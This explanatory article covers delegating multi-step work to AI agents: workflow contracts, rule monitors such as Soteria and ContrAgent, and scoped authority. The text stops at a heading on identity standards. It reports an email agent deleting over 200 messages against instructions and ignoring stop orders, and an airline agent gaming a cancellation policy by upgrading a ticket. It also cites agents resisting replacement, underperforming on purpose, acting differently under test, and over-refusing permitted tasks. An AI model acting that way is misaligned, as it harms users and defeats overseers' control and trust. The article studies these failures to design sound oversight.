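# Delegating multi-step work to AI agents: workflow contracts, budgets, exceptions and responsibility

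## What it means to hand multi-step work to an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over several steps by calling tools, such as a search engine, a database or a payment system, and reading the results. Most current agents run on large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. An agent can act on its answers instead of leaving that to the user, so a person or an organisation (the delegator) can hand it a whole piece of work and collect the result. Definitions of "agent" differ in detail. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote for companies, describes features that agents commonly share. They plan, decide and act with some independence over multiple steps, towards a goal that a user has set.

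In a hypothetical example, a company's accounts department gives its supplier invoices to an agent. For each invoice, the agent reads the document, matches it to the purchase order (what the company ordered) and the delivery record (what arrived), enters it in the accounts, schedules the payment and emails the supplier. A clerk could ask a chatbot about any one of these steps, but the department has handed the agent the whole process from receipt to payment, including the small decisions along the way and some actions that move money.

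### The loop, the harness and sub-agents

An AI agent works by repeating a simple loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's software agent. Ordinary software combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a request for an action such as reading a file or running a command. If it returns a tool call, the software carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call.

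Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example in its documentation in which a user asks an agent to fix a program's failing tests. In the first turn, the model runs the tests, and three fail. In the second, it reads the two relevant files. In the third, it edits one of them and runs the tests again, and all three pass. In the fourth, it reports the fix in a sentence, and the loop ends. Nobody wrote that sequence down beforehand. The invoice agent would work the same way. If the purchasing system returned two orders instead of one, the agent's next call would depend on what those orders contained.

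The loop stops when the model sends a message without a tool call, and nothing in the loop tests whether the work is complete. Bolin notes that the closing message may even be a question to the user. An agent may also lose instructions during a long run, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window) and a run may include hundreds of tool calls. When the window fills up, the software replaces older history with a summary. Anthropic warns that the summary may omit specific instructions from early in the conversation. A rule such as "never pay without a delivery record", typed once at the start, could therefore disappear before the run ends. Anthropic advises developers to keep lasting rules in a file that the software adds to every request.

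The software around the model is called the harness. In the words of Anthropic's glossary, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) defines the harness as the layer between the model and its environment, and includes in it a permission model that sorts actions into those the agent may take automatically, those that need approval and those that are off limits. A sandbox is a closed environment that determines what the agent can reach, and permissions determine what the agent may do inside it without asking.

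Delegators can set limits on an agent only because the model itself just produces output. The harness carries out the model's calls, such as a payment, so it can also refuse them, whatever the model has written. The model then receives the refusal as the result of its call and, according to Anthropic, typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. A spending rule placed in the harness rather than the prompt therefore doesn't rely on the model to follow it. This protection covers only what the harness controls. Bolin explains that Codex's sandbox applies to the tool Codex supplies for running commands, while tools from other suppliers must provide their own safeguards.

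An agent can also pass part of its task to another agent. *RocketSmith* (2026), a paper on using agents to manufacture rockets, describes such a sub-agent as a child instance with its own context window and instructions and a subset of the tools. The invoice agent might give a forty-page scanned invoice to a sub-agent and get back the supplier, the total and the order number. This keeps the main agent's context short. It also allows narrower permissions, because the sub-agent that reads the scan needs no access to payments. IMDA points out this advantage for multi-agent systems generally. However, the main agent receives only the sub-agent's summary, so if that leaves out a clause about a disputed delivery, nothing in the main agent's context shows that the clause exists.

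### Delegation, fixed scripts and split tasks

A company can process invoices without an agent, using a script that posts an invoice when the order number and the total agree and sends everything else to a clerk. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide for developers, makes the now usual distinction between workflows, in which models and tools follow code paths a programmer set in advance, and agents, in which the model directs its own process and choice of tools. A workflow can include a language model, for example to read the scan, and is still a workflow because the programmer chose the path. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks where predictability matters, and agents where nobody can foresee the number of steps. IMDA observes that most company systems combine fixed rules with some freedom for the agent. A sensible invoice system would probably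 use a script for the clean matches and an agent for the difficult invoices.

An agent's freedom to decide how to do its work is separate from the power of its tools. IMDA uses "action-space" for the range of actions open to an agent and "autonomy" for the degree to which it decides how to reach the goal. An agent that can make payments but must follow a detailed procedure has a large action-space and little autonomy. An agent that is free to choose how it investigates a mismatch, but can only read files, has a small action-space and a lot of autonomy.

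Delegating a job also involves more than dividing it into sub-tasks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework paper from Google DeepMind, argues that delegation assigns responsibility and authority along with the sub-tasks, and so makes someone accountable for the outcome. Its definition of "intelligent delegation" adds clear roles and boundaries, clear intent and ways of establishing trust between the parties. The list of five invoice steps divides the work, but it leaves open whether the agent may accept an invoice that is 2% above the order, and who is responsible if that was a mistake. Once the department has settled those points, it has delegated the work.

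Accountability is harder to transfer. Suppose A delegates to B, and B passes part of the work to C. Tomašev and colleagues hold B answerable to A for the whole task, even if C is at fault, though B may seek recourse from C. For long chains they propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human for fresh authority. The scheme comes from subcontracting and works where each agent is backed by a company that can pay, but not for a sub-agent inside the same company's software, from which nobody can recover anything. The law also offers little support for treating the software as a party. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal article, reports an apparent consensus that an AI agent is not an agent under common law. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a standard summary of American law, computer programs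 are instruments of the people who use them. If the invoice agent pays the wrong supplier, a person or organisation therefore has to answer for it.

### The principal-agent problem

Economists have long studied the trouble with letting someone else decide, which they call the principal-agent problem. The principal, such as an employer, delegates work to an agent, which in this older sense means anyone who acts for the principal, such as an employee. The agent may want different things from the principal and usually knows things the principal cannot see. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) explains the two standard forms of the problem. Adverse selection, or hidden information, is about what the agent is like before the principal takes it on, and moral hazard, or hidden action, is about what it does afterwards. The paper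 illustrates moral hazard with a gold mine whose owner cannot observe how hard the miner works. Hard work raises the chance of finding gold from one in three to two in three. On a flat wage the miner has no reason to make the effort, and the owner can expect a profit of $1,000. If the owner instead pays $100 for finding gold and nothing otherwise, the miner works hard and the expected profit rises to about $1,433. Such remedies cost money and rarely solve the problem completely. Jensen and Meckling (1976) identified three "agency costs": the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on assurances, and the loss that remains because the agent still decides differently from how the principal would have. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies their theory to AI.

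The problem of unequal information applies to AI agents almost unchanged. Rauba and colleagues point out that a supervising agent does not see everything its sub-agents have read, cannot interpret the billions of numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and often gets an explanation written afterwards instead of the reasoning itself. The difficulty of stating a goal completely also remains. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, an agent told to "resolve tickets quickly" closes them unresolved. An invoice agent told to clear the backlog by Friday could similarly accept doubtful matches.

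The miner's bonus has no obvious counterpart for AI agents. *Governing AI Agents* questions whether financial rewards or penalties would change how an agent works, and whether ordinary monitoring can keep up with agents' speed and scale. Agents may also comply too readily, which is the opposite of the miner's fault. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from organisation theory for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. In current models, they argue, this zone covers nearly every instruction that does not trigger a safety rule, so a misunderstanding can pass down a chain of agents without any of them questioning it.

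Researchers disagree about whether AI agents have interests of their own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* holds that they have none, and attributes the whole problem to incomplete instructions and differing information. Rauba and colleagues disagree, citing simulated tests in which models threatened with replacement acted against the goals of the people they worked for. Tomašev and colleagues take a middle position. They say that most present agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that models in controlled experiments have underperformed on purpose and behaved differently when they detected a test. Controls are necessary whichever view is right. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that unequal information can make an agent act against the principal's wishes even when the two have identical incentives.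 But the choice of controls depends on which view is right. If misunderstanding is the only danger, the department can learn a good deal by asking the agent what it did, but if the agent might mislead, the department needs records that the agent did not write, such as the harness's own log of tool calls.

### Which tasks need tighter control

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven attributes of a task that affect how to delegate it, including complexity, duration, cost and how subjective success is. Criticality, uncertainty, verifiability and reversibility matter most in deciding how tightly to govern the work.

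Criticality is the importance of the task and the severity of the consequences if it goes wrong. Booking a stationery invoice to the wrong budget line is a nuisance, but paying a large invoice into a stranger's bank account may be a disaster. Uncertainty covers ambiguity in the inputs and the surroundings, and doubt about the chance of success. It is low for a regular supplier's monthly invoice that always comes in the same format, and high for a new supplier's first invoice, handwritten and for a partial delivery. The paper accepts rigid, planned checks for stable work. Where uncertainty is high, it calls for people to step in as problems arise, since nobody can place the checkpoints well in advance.

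Verifiability is how easily and cheaply someone can check the result. The paper contrasts formal verification of code with open-ended research. A delegator who can run a proof checker hardly needs to trust whoever wrote the proof, but research requires either a trustworthy worker or expensive supervision. The paper therefore proposes splitting a task until each part has a checkable output ("contract-first decomposition"). Reversibility is how fully someone can undo the task's effects, which is easier after drafting an email than after sending it.

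The framework turns these attributes into rules. For routine work of low criticality and high reversibility, an agent can hold standing permissions. In high-stakes settings, it should get access only for the duration of the task and, where appropriate, with a person's approval. If a sub-task fails, the system may give it to another agent if it is reversible, but must stop or call a human if it is irreversible and critical. The attributes also interact. An easy check is worth much less after an irreversible step, so a task that scores well on verifiability can still need a pause before, for example, the agent sends a payment. IMDA's similar list for judging risk includes the scope of the agent's actions, their reversibility and the agent's autonomy.

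*Intelligent AI Delegation* goes well beyond single tasks. It sets five requirements:

- continuous assessment of what each agent can do and how loaded it is
- the ability to change plans or switch agents in mid-task
- records that make both process and result open to audit
- markets that match tasks to agents on a large scale
- resilience against failures that spread from one agent to others

Much of the design assumes an open economy in which agents bid for work, build reputations and post bonds against bad performance. A company with one invoice agent needs little of this, but the task attributes still apply unchanged.

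The paper proposes a framework but reports no experiments. *Minimal Oversight* (2026), a later paper on allocating oversight in systems of agents, describes it as comprehensive but conceptual, without formal bounds or theorems. The framework gives no scale for its attributes, so two managers could follow it and still grade the same task differently. It is best used as a checklist, based on research into human organisations and on existing security practice.

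### The invoice agent, step by step

Verifiability and reversibility separate the five steps of the invented case fairly clearly.

| Step | How easy to check | How hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | Easy: compare the extracted figures with the document | Easy: read it again |
| Match it to the order and delivery record | Easy if quantities and prices agree; harder with partial deliveries or vague descriptions | Easy: nothing has changed outside the agent's working notes |
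| Enter it in the accounts | Easy: the entry must agree with the invoice and the books must balance | Moderate: a correcting entry repairs it, but other reports may already include the error |
| Schedule the payment | Amount and date easy; ownership of the bank account hard | Easy until the bank executes the payment, hard afterwards |
| Email the supplier | Facts easy; tone and implied promises harder | Hard: a second email can correct the first but not recall it |

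A clerk can cancel Thursday's transfer with one click on Monday, but by Friday the company has to ask the recipient for the money back. The payment is also the step where checking is weakest, because the agent may have taken the bank details from the invoice, which is the document a fraudster would forge. Comparing the invoice with the order would confirm the amount but miss the fraud. The email carries risk too, though it looks harmless by comparison and a department might well let the agent send it unsupervised. A line such as "we accept the revised price" would reach the supplier within seconds, and the supplier may act on it before anyone in the accounts department has read it.

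## Workflow contracts: stating the task, its limits and its end

"Process our supplier invoices" is too vague to delegate. It leaves open when an invoice counts as processed, which tools the agent may use and when it should give up. A workflow contract specifies a delegated task's inputs, outputs, permitted tools, limits, success criteria and stopping conditions before the work starts, and software enforces at least part of it.

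A workflow contract differs from a prompt in that it is enforced. A prompt can contain the same lines but relies on the model to follow them. A permission covers less than a contract. It gives the agent access to the payment tool without settling which payments the agent may make, after which checks, or when the job is over. A service-level agreement is a promise about performance across many cases, such as paying 95% of invoices within thirty days. The parties check afterwards whether the promise was kept, whereas a workflow contract applies to each run and can stop it halfway. A legal contract binds people and companies, who can go to court over it, and the invoice agent cannot be a party to one.

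*Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* (Holmström, 2026), a management research article from City University of Hong Kong Press, describes a similar idea called a delegation contract, an internal record of what one agent may do in one workflow. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary of what AI can do. A system may handle one step well and fail at the next, even though the two look alike, so good results on the first are weak evidence for the second. Holmström's example is a team that answers customers' billing questions. An agent drafts the replies and a person sends them. Then somebody adds one-click sending to the screen, and the agent's advice becomes company action although nobody decided that it should.

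Holmström's sample contract for this team lets the agent send a standard reply about an invoice's status if it has found the matching ledger record. The agent may not waive fees, change payment terms or close a complaint that mentions hardship. The template also has fields for an accountable manager, for who can suspend the agent and how, and for events that require fresh approval, such as a new model version or a changed prompt. A company's AI policy sets general rules and a model evaluation measures performance, but neither authorises a particular agent to take a particular action. The article is a conceptual proposal, and Holmström reports no results from organisations using the template.

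### From bidding for tasks to bounding them

Computer scientists used contracts to coordinate programs long before language models. In the Contract Net Protocol, which Reid Smith published in 1980, one program announces a task, others bid based on their abilities, and the first awards the task to the most suitable bidder. In *Agent Contracts* (2026), Ye and Tan point out that this protocol settles who should do a task, and they propose a contract that also sets limits on how it may be done. They find that newer protocols, which connect agents to tools and to each other, don't limit how many resources an agent uses or how long it runs. All eight agent-building toolkits they compared can cap the number of iterations, but none offers a formal contract with success criteria.

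Ye and Tan write their contract as C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ). The right-hand column shows what the accounts department might enter for its invoice agent.

| Part | Content | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs (I) | What the agent receives, and rules for rejecting bad input | One supplier invoice whose order number exists in the purchasing system |
| Outputs (O) | What it must deliver, with format and minimum quality | An accounting entry, a scheduled payment, an email to the supplier and a record of the match |
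| Skills (S) | Tools and knowledge it may use | Read invoices, orders, delivery records and the supplier register; post entries; schedule payments; send emails from a template |
| Resources (R) | Caps on what it may consume | 60 tool calls; $2 of model use |
| Time (T) | Start and maximum duration | 30 minutes from receipt |
| Success criteria (Φ) | Measurable conditions, each with a weight | Price within 2% of the order; goods delivered; entry balances; payment goes to the account in the register; email sent |
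| Termination (Ψ) | Events that end the run whatever its progress | A cap reached; a clerk cancels; the accounting system stays down after three attempts |

Inputs and resources are separate parts because a one-page invoice can still need a long investigation. The harness can enforce the caps by counting after each action and halting the run. Ye and Tan's experiments mostly concern those caps. They say less about whether success criteria capture what a delegator wants, and the rule for combining the criteria needs care. The agent has fulfilled the contract when

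Σ wᵢ · 1[φᵢ] ≥ θ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion φᵢ, the bracket is 1 if the agent has met the criterion and 0 otherwise, and θ is a threshold. Suppose the department gives its five criteria the weights 0.25, 0.25, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, in the order of the table, and sets the threshold at 0.8. A run without the email scores 0.9 and passes, which seems reasonable, but a run that pays into the wrong bank account also passes, with a score of 0.8.

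If the weights add up to 1, a criterion is indispensable only when its weight is greater than 1 − θ. With a threshold of 0.8, that means more than 0.2, so at most four criteria can be indispensable. The department could raise the threshold to 1, but then a missing email would make the whole run fail. It would do better to join the essential conditions with "and" into a single criterion weighted above 0.2, which Ye and Tan's format allows.

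A contract begins as a draft and becomes active once someone starts it and the resources are available. It ends as "fulfilled" if the agent meets the success criteria within its limits, "violated" if the agent first breaks a limit on resources or time, "expired" if the time runs out, or "terminated" if someone cancels the run. Ye and Tan want every contract to end in exactly one of these states so that the records are unambiguous, but their definitions overlap. An invoice run that exceeds its time limit, for example, is both "violated" and "expired". Their formal transition rules reduce the overlap by using "violated" only for resource limits. However, those rules apply the label as soon as consumption equals the cap, while the contract elsewhere allows the agent to use its full budget. An agent that finishes the job on the last tool call in its budget has therefore both fulfilled and violated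 the contract.

Two other endings have no state. An unrecoverable error ends the run under part Ψ, but "terminated" covers only cancellation from outside. There is also no state for handing the case to a person, since Ye and Tan leave contracts with human approval to future work. For invoices, a handover to a clerk would probably be the most common ending after success, and often the correct one. The department should add handover as a fifth state and decide which state applies when two fit.

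### Splitting a task until each part can be checked

Success criteria are of little use if nobody can tell whether the agent has met them. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose contract-first decomposition, in which the delegator splits a task until every part can be verified with an available check, such as an automated software test or a formal proof. Their framework allows delegation only when this condition is met. The delegator then specifies each part's role, resource limits and reporting intervals, and the credentials a worker needs.

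"Match the invoice" can be split into several checks that a simple program can do by comparing two fields, such as whether the order number exists, whether the quantities agree with the order and with the delivery record, and whether the price is within 2%. But if the invoice lists "assorted fittings" and the order lists twelve separate items, further splitting does not help, and someone has to judge whether they are the same goods. In *How agents can delegate better*, a guide for Google Cloud's customers, Tomasev and Yadav (2026) concede that it may not be possible to make a plan in which everything can be graded reliably. They consider it useful to know which parts can't be, because those parts show where human time is best spent.

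A more serious limit is that every part of a job can pass its checks while the job as a whole fails. A supplier might send the same invoice twice under different numbers. Both copies match the same order and delivery, so both runs meet all their criteria and the company pays twice. Some checks therefore have to cover the whole job, or even all the jobs together.

### Rules about the order of actions

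Other mistakes come from doing allowed steps in the wrong order. For example, an agent is allowed to match invoices and schedule payments, but matching an invoice is pointless if the agent has already paid it.

Rules for a single tool call come in two kinds. A precondition must hold before the call and a postcondition after it. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, give the example of a payment tool that requires a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantees a confirmation number in return. A rule about order has to refer to earlier calls as well, so they write it as a logical formula over the record of everything the agent has done. One of their formulas allows an airline agent to cancel a reservation only after checking that no flight on it has already been flown. The invoice rule would have the same form:

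∀p: Pay. ∃m: Match. m ≺ p ∧ m.invoice = p.invoice ∧ m.result = true

In words, every payment needs an earlier match (≺ means "happened before") with the same invoice number and a positive result. Without the condition on the number, the agent could match one invoice and pay another. The system, Soteria, can also trace where a value came from. In the airline case, a refund amount must come from a lookup of the reservation. A similar rule for invoices would require the bank account in a payment to come from the supplier register. That would block a payment to an account number printed on a forged invoice, unless the fraudster had also got into the register.

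*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Its system, ContrAgent, would express the basic rule as "no payment until a match, or no payment at all". Software translates the formula into an automaton, a simple machine with a few states. It starts in "unmatched", and a successful match moves it to "matched". If the agent proposes a payment while the automaton is still in "unmatched", the monitor blocks the call and returns the reason to the model. The monitor needs only the current state and the proposed call, so a check takes no longer at the end of a long run than at the start.

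Refusing a call can enforce a rule like "never do this before that", but not one like "email the supplier after every payment", because no single call breaks that rule and the email could always come later. ContrAgent reminds the agent of outstanding duties and records a failure if any remain when the run ends. Soteria checks before the run that every path to completion in the agent's plan includes the follow-up step.

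### What enforcement costs in completed tasks

To prepare Soteria, a language model drafts the formulas from a written policy, and people check and correct them, which took a few hours for each of the three test sets. For each task, a model then writes a plan as a flowchart with conditions. The program verifier Dafny checks that every planned call meets its precondition, that the plan has no dead ends and that no path through it breaks a rule. If a check fails, the planner gets the error message and tries again, up to eight times. The agent may still depart from the plan during the run, so a monitor also checks each actual call. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent can see from the plan which steps remain open.

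He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks, which covered airline customer service, shop customer service, and work with files and documents chosen from the Toolathlon benchmark. Soteria's runs contained no violations, while no rival method kept more than 93% of its runs free of violations on any of the three sets. The results for Claude Opus 4.6, the most successful of the four models, show a drawback of Soteria.

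| | Completed, no enforcement | Completed without a violation, no enforcement | Completed with Soteria (all without a violation) | Cost per task, without and with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% | $0.32 / $0.80 |
| Shop | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.37 / $0.64 |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.97 / $0.43 |

In customer service, the agent completed more work with the rules than without them. On its own, Opus often looked up everything it needed in the shop tasks and then passed the customer to a human. It made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that called for one, but in all of them when it had a plan that named the next step. On Toolathlon, the rules reduced the number of tasks Opus completed by more than a third, and the completion rate of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 16.3% to 9.3%. Most of the lost completions had involved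 a violation, but some of the rules there are only good practice, such as reading a file back after writing it, so a delegator who only wants the file would still count these as losses.

The perfect compliance score is partly a result of the design, because the monitor blocks whatever the formulas forbid and He and colleagues used the same formulas to count violations. They also corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results. The monitor seems to matter more than the verified plan. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, an unverified plan gave 44% clean completions and 13 violations, and verification changed this only to 46% and 10 violations. Adding a library of reusable sub-plans gave 50% and 12 violations, and then adding the monitor gave 60% and none. In five repeat runs with fewer planning attempts, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec, a simpler rule monitor,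 averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

The sub-plans offer some support for contract-first decomposition. Each covers one standard procedure, such as a refund, and has its own precondition and postcondition. With them, 65 of 68 plans passed verification, compared with 38 of 60 when the model wrote each plan in one piece.

ContrAgent has no planner and costs less to run. Xiao and colleagues tested it on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven fields. The written procedure allows some of these tasks and forbids others. Without any rules, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 91% of the permitted tasks but held back on only 32% of the forbidden ones. With the procedure in its prompt, it held back on 94% of the forbidden tasks but refused too many permitted ones, completing only 64%. When a second model judged every call, the system held back on 98% of the forbidden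 tasks but completed only 24% of the permitted ones. With ContrAgent, it held back on 98% and completed 90%. Enforcement therefore reduced completion of permitted tasks by one percentage point on average, and it added about 0.14 seconds per task.

Some losses were larger than that average. In healthcare, completion fell from 90% to 83%, because the agent received the refusal and its explanation but did not try again. On tasks with only one or two rules, it fell from 93% to 78%. The advantage of enforcement was much clearer on long procedures. The prompted model completed 87% of permitted tasks with one or two rules and 18% with ten or more, while ContrAgent never dropped below 77%. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a small model from 2025, and newer ones probably follow long instructions better, so the advantage over prompting may have narrowed.

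### Every contract is incomplete

A monitor enforces only the rules that someone has written. When Xiao and colleagues applied ContrAgent's rules to 5,435 recorded SOPBench runs known to be unsafe, the rules caught about 75% of them. Almost all the misses came from gaps in the rules, since better reading of the records raised the share caught by only 0.3 percentage points.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that the goals people set for AI systems are routinely incomplete, for the same reasons that contracts are, and that this is largely unavoidable. A complete contingent contract would specify the reward for every action in every possible situation. Nobody can write one, because the parties cannot foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and some facts are too costly to prove to whoever enforces the contract. Even a promise to deliver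 a hundred pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, because neither side means it to hold if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, whose possible outputs are far too numerous to specify one by one.

Gaps become dangerous when an agent follows the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. In one of the unguarded airline runs that He and colleagues describe, a customer wanted to cancel two reservations. The policy allows cancellation in certain cases, such as when the ticket is in business class. The agent upgraded one of the reservations to business class and then cancelled both. The run scored full marks on the benchmark because the reservations ended up cancelled.

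Soteria would have stopped that run, because the agent never checked whether any flight had been flown. But Soteria's two cancellation formulas require only that check and an earlier lookup that shows a permitted reason, such as a business-class cabin. An agent that upgraded the ticket, looked it up again, ran the check and then cancelled would satisfy both formulas. An invoice agent with write access to purchase orders could do the same by raising the order to match the invoice.

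An experiment with a simulated catering contract gives little reason to rely on agents to keep to the spirit of an agreement by themselves. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) had language-model agents negotiate as customer and supplier, then carry out the contract over several weeks of changing prices and spoiled goods. The agents broke their agreements with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of episodes, even when the terms were easy to meet. Direct instructions or institutional incentives against breach cut this to between 2.8% and 13.1%, at a considerable cost in earnings. The agents also left out clauses for unexpected events unless prompted to include them. These agents were pursuing their own profit against another party, unlike an accounts department's agent. Still, the result is a reason not to let an agent draft the contract for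 its sub-agents without review.

One way to deal with gaps is to check the procedure as well as the outcome. Xiao and colleagues did this with recorded runs from another customer-service benchmark, in which Claude 3.7 had achieved the right outcome in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the field. When they also required the agent to follow the written policy, the figure fell to zero in every field. Nearly the whole drop came from one rule, which forbids writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the figures were 59%, 26% and 19%. Procedural checks find problems that outcome checks miss, but the delegator has to decide which rules matter. The rules also have gaps, as the airline formulas show.

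Another reply is to give the agent a duty to ask. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when a request is formally allowed but ambiguous in its context, and then to challenge the delegator or call in a person. The harness cannot enforce this duty, which depends on the model's judgement in cases the written rules don't settle. Agents can also ask too much, as Opus did when it gave up on shop tasks it could have finished. Part of the duty can go into the contract as a list of triggers. Holmström's list includes contradictory records, signs of fraud and repeated complaints. For the invoice agent, a trigger could be any change to an order after the invoice has arrived, which would catch the trick with the raised order.

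The contract can also include terms for its own revision. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that people sometimes leave gaps on purpose, planning to renegotiate when they know more. Tomašev and colleagues want renegotiation clauses for unforeseen events, and Holmström's fresh approvals serve a similar purpose inside a company. The accounts department might find after a month that most handovers to clerks involve partial deliveries, and write a rule for them. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that a sufficiently advanced system that expects people to rewrite its goals might withhold information to influence the new version. This is one more reason for the department to base its revisions on the harness's log and the clerks' corrections.

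## Authority: what an agent may do and on whose behalf

When an agent asks a bank to make a payment, the bank has to decide whether to move the money based on the request and the credential attached to it. The bank never reads the workflow contract, which may list "schedule payments" among the agent's tools, so someone has to put the department's decision to allow those payments into a form that outside systems can check.

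An agent has the ability to do something if one of its tools can do it. It has permission if the system at the other end accepts the call. It has authority only if someone entitled to do so has given it the right to act on their behalf. Suppose the accounting software bundles "schedule payments" with "edit suppliers' bank details". An agent given that bundle can change bank details, and the software will accept the change, even though nobody in the department meant to give the agent that right. If instead a manager has authorised payments but nobody has set up the access, this only delays the work by a day.

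### The deleted emails

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. According to TechBriefly (2026), Yue asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had done well for weeks on a test inbox, but in her larger, real inbox it deleted more than 200 emails. Krebs on Security (2026) recounts that her messages ordering it to stop had no effect, and she had to run to the computer hosting it.

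LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* says the failure happened during compaction, when a long run's history is summarised. *Comment on NIST NCCoE Concept Paper*, a public comment to the US standards agency NIST, adds that the summary dropped the instruction to wait and that the agent had full permissions over the mailbox throughout. The published accounts seem to be based on Yue's own posts, so the diagnosis is probably hers rather than an outside investigator's.

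In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) concludes from the case that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. The agent needed only read access to suggest deletions. If it had held a read-only credential, the mail service would have refused every deletion, even if the agent had lost the instruction to wait. The order to stop was as weak as the order to wait, since both were only text for the model. Cancelling the agent's access at the mail service would have stopped the deletions without the agent's cooperation.

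### Why a borrowed login fails

Giving an invoice agent a clerk's username and password is the quickest way to get it running. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, describes this as a common pattern and objects that it destroys accountability. If the agent pays the wrong supplier, the log shows the clerk's name, just as it would if the clerk had made the payment. The clerk can blame the agent, but the log can't confirm whether that is true. The agent also gets all of the clerk's permissions, including those unrelated to invoices, and the company cannot lock out the agent without locking out the clerk.

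An API key, a long string that software sends in place of a password, is little better. Anyone who has the key can use it, it usually gives access to the whole service, and people often leave keys in configuration files and logs. In May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and five partner agencies warned in joint guidance of accountability gaps and of agents gaining more privileges than intended. In one of the guidance's scenarios, as summarised by Enterprise Security Tech, a compromised agent with excessive permissions approves payments while the audit log looks legitimate.

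### Passing authority on, step by step

NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and rights, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it. A company can use SPIFFE, an existing standard, to issue such identities internally to running software. Its logs can then record actions under the invoice agent's identity instead of the clerk's.

An identity alone doesn't give an agent permission to do anything. Companies mostly grant permission through OAuth, the standard that lets people connect an application to their calendar without handing over a password. For example, a manager logs in to the accounting system and approves the agent's access. The system then issues the agent a token, a string that the agent sends with each request. If the token identifies both the manager and the agent, the system can also log whom the agent acted for.

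Traditional tokens grant broad categories of access, such as "payments". A newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, allows much narrower grants. For an invoice of $4,000 and a tolerance of 2%, the token could cover a single payment of at most $4,080 to one supplier's registered account before five o'clock on Friday. It would not allow the agent to edit the supplier register, pay someone else, pay a forged total of $40,000 or pay again next week. NIST also recommends tokens that work at only one service. Another method ties the token to a secret key that the agent holds, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

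Authority has to shrink again whenever the agent passes work to a sub-agent. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, defines the effective authority at the end of a chain as the intersection of what everyone along it holds, counting only grants that have not expired:

A = C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

Here C₁ is what the manager may do, and Cₙ is what the last sub-agent may do. In the invented example, someone mistakenly set the sub-agent's limit too high.

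| | Largest payment | Payees | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | $50,000 | All registered suppliers | The year |
| Invoice agent | $5,000 | All registered suppliers | The day |
| Sub-agent | $20,000 | One supplier | 30 minutes |
| Effective authority | $5,000 | One supplier | 30 minutes |

The mistake does no harm, because the sub-agent cannot receive more authority than the invoice agent could pass on. Tallam traces the idea to macaroons, an earlier type of credential that lets a holder add restrictions but lets nobody remove them. In tests of a partial implementation, the rule held in every trial and each decision took a few millionths of a second. Tallam argues for the design's guarantees without formally proving them, and has not yet tested the full system with live agents.

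The intersection is meant to prevent the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with little authority gets a program with more authority to misuse that authority. It does so for calls the sub-agent makes itself. But suppose a sub-agent without payment rights reads a forged invoice and reports a false total, which the main agent then pays. The intersection doesn't block the payment, because the main agent is using its own authority within its own limits. Narrow grants limit the damage from such a deception but don't detect it.

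Grants also need an expiry time, which works even if everybody forgets about the agent, whereas revocation requires someone to act. Revocation can also take effect late, because some services check only a token's signature and date, without asking the issuer whether it is still valid. These services will accept a revoked token until it expires, which is a good reason to issue tokens that last minutes instead of months. Revoking the invoice agent's access also does not cancel the payments it has already scheduled, so the department must look for those separately.

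### Identity standards in December 2026

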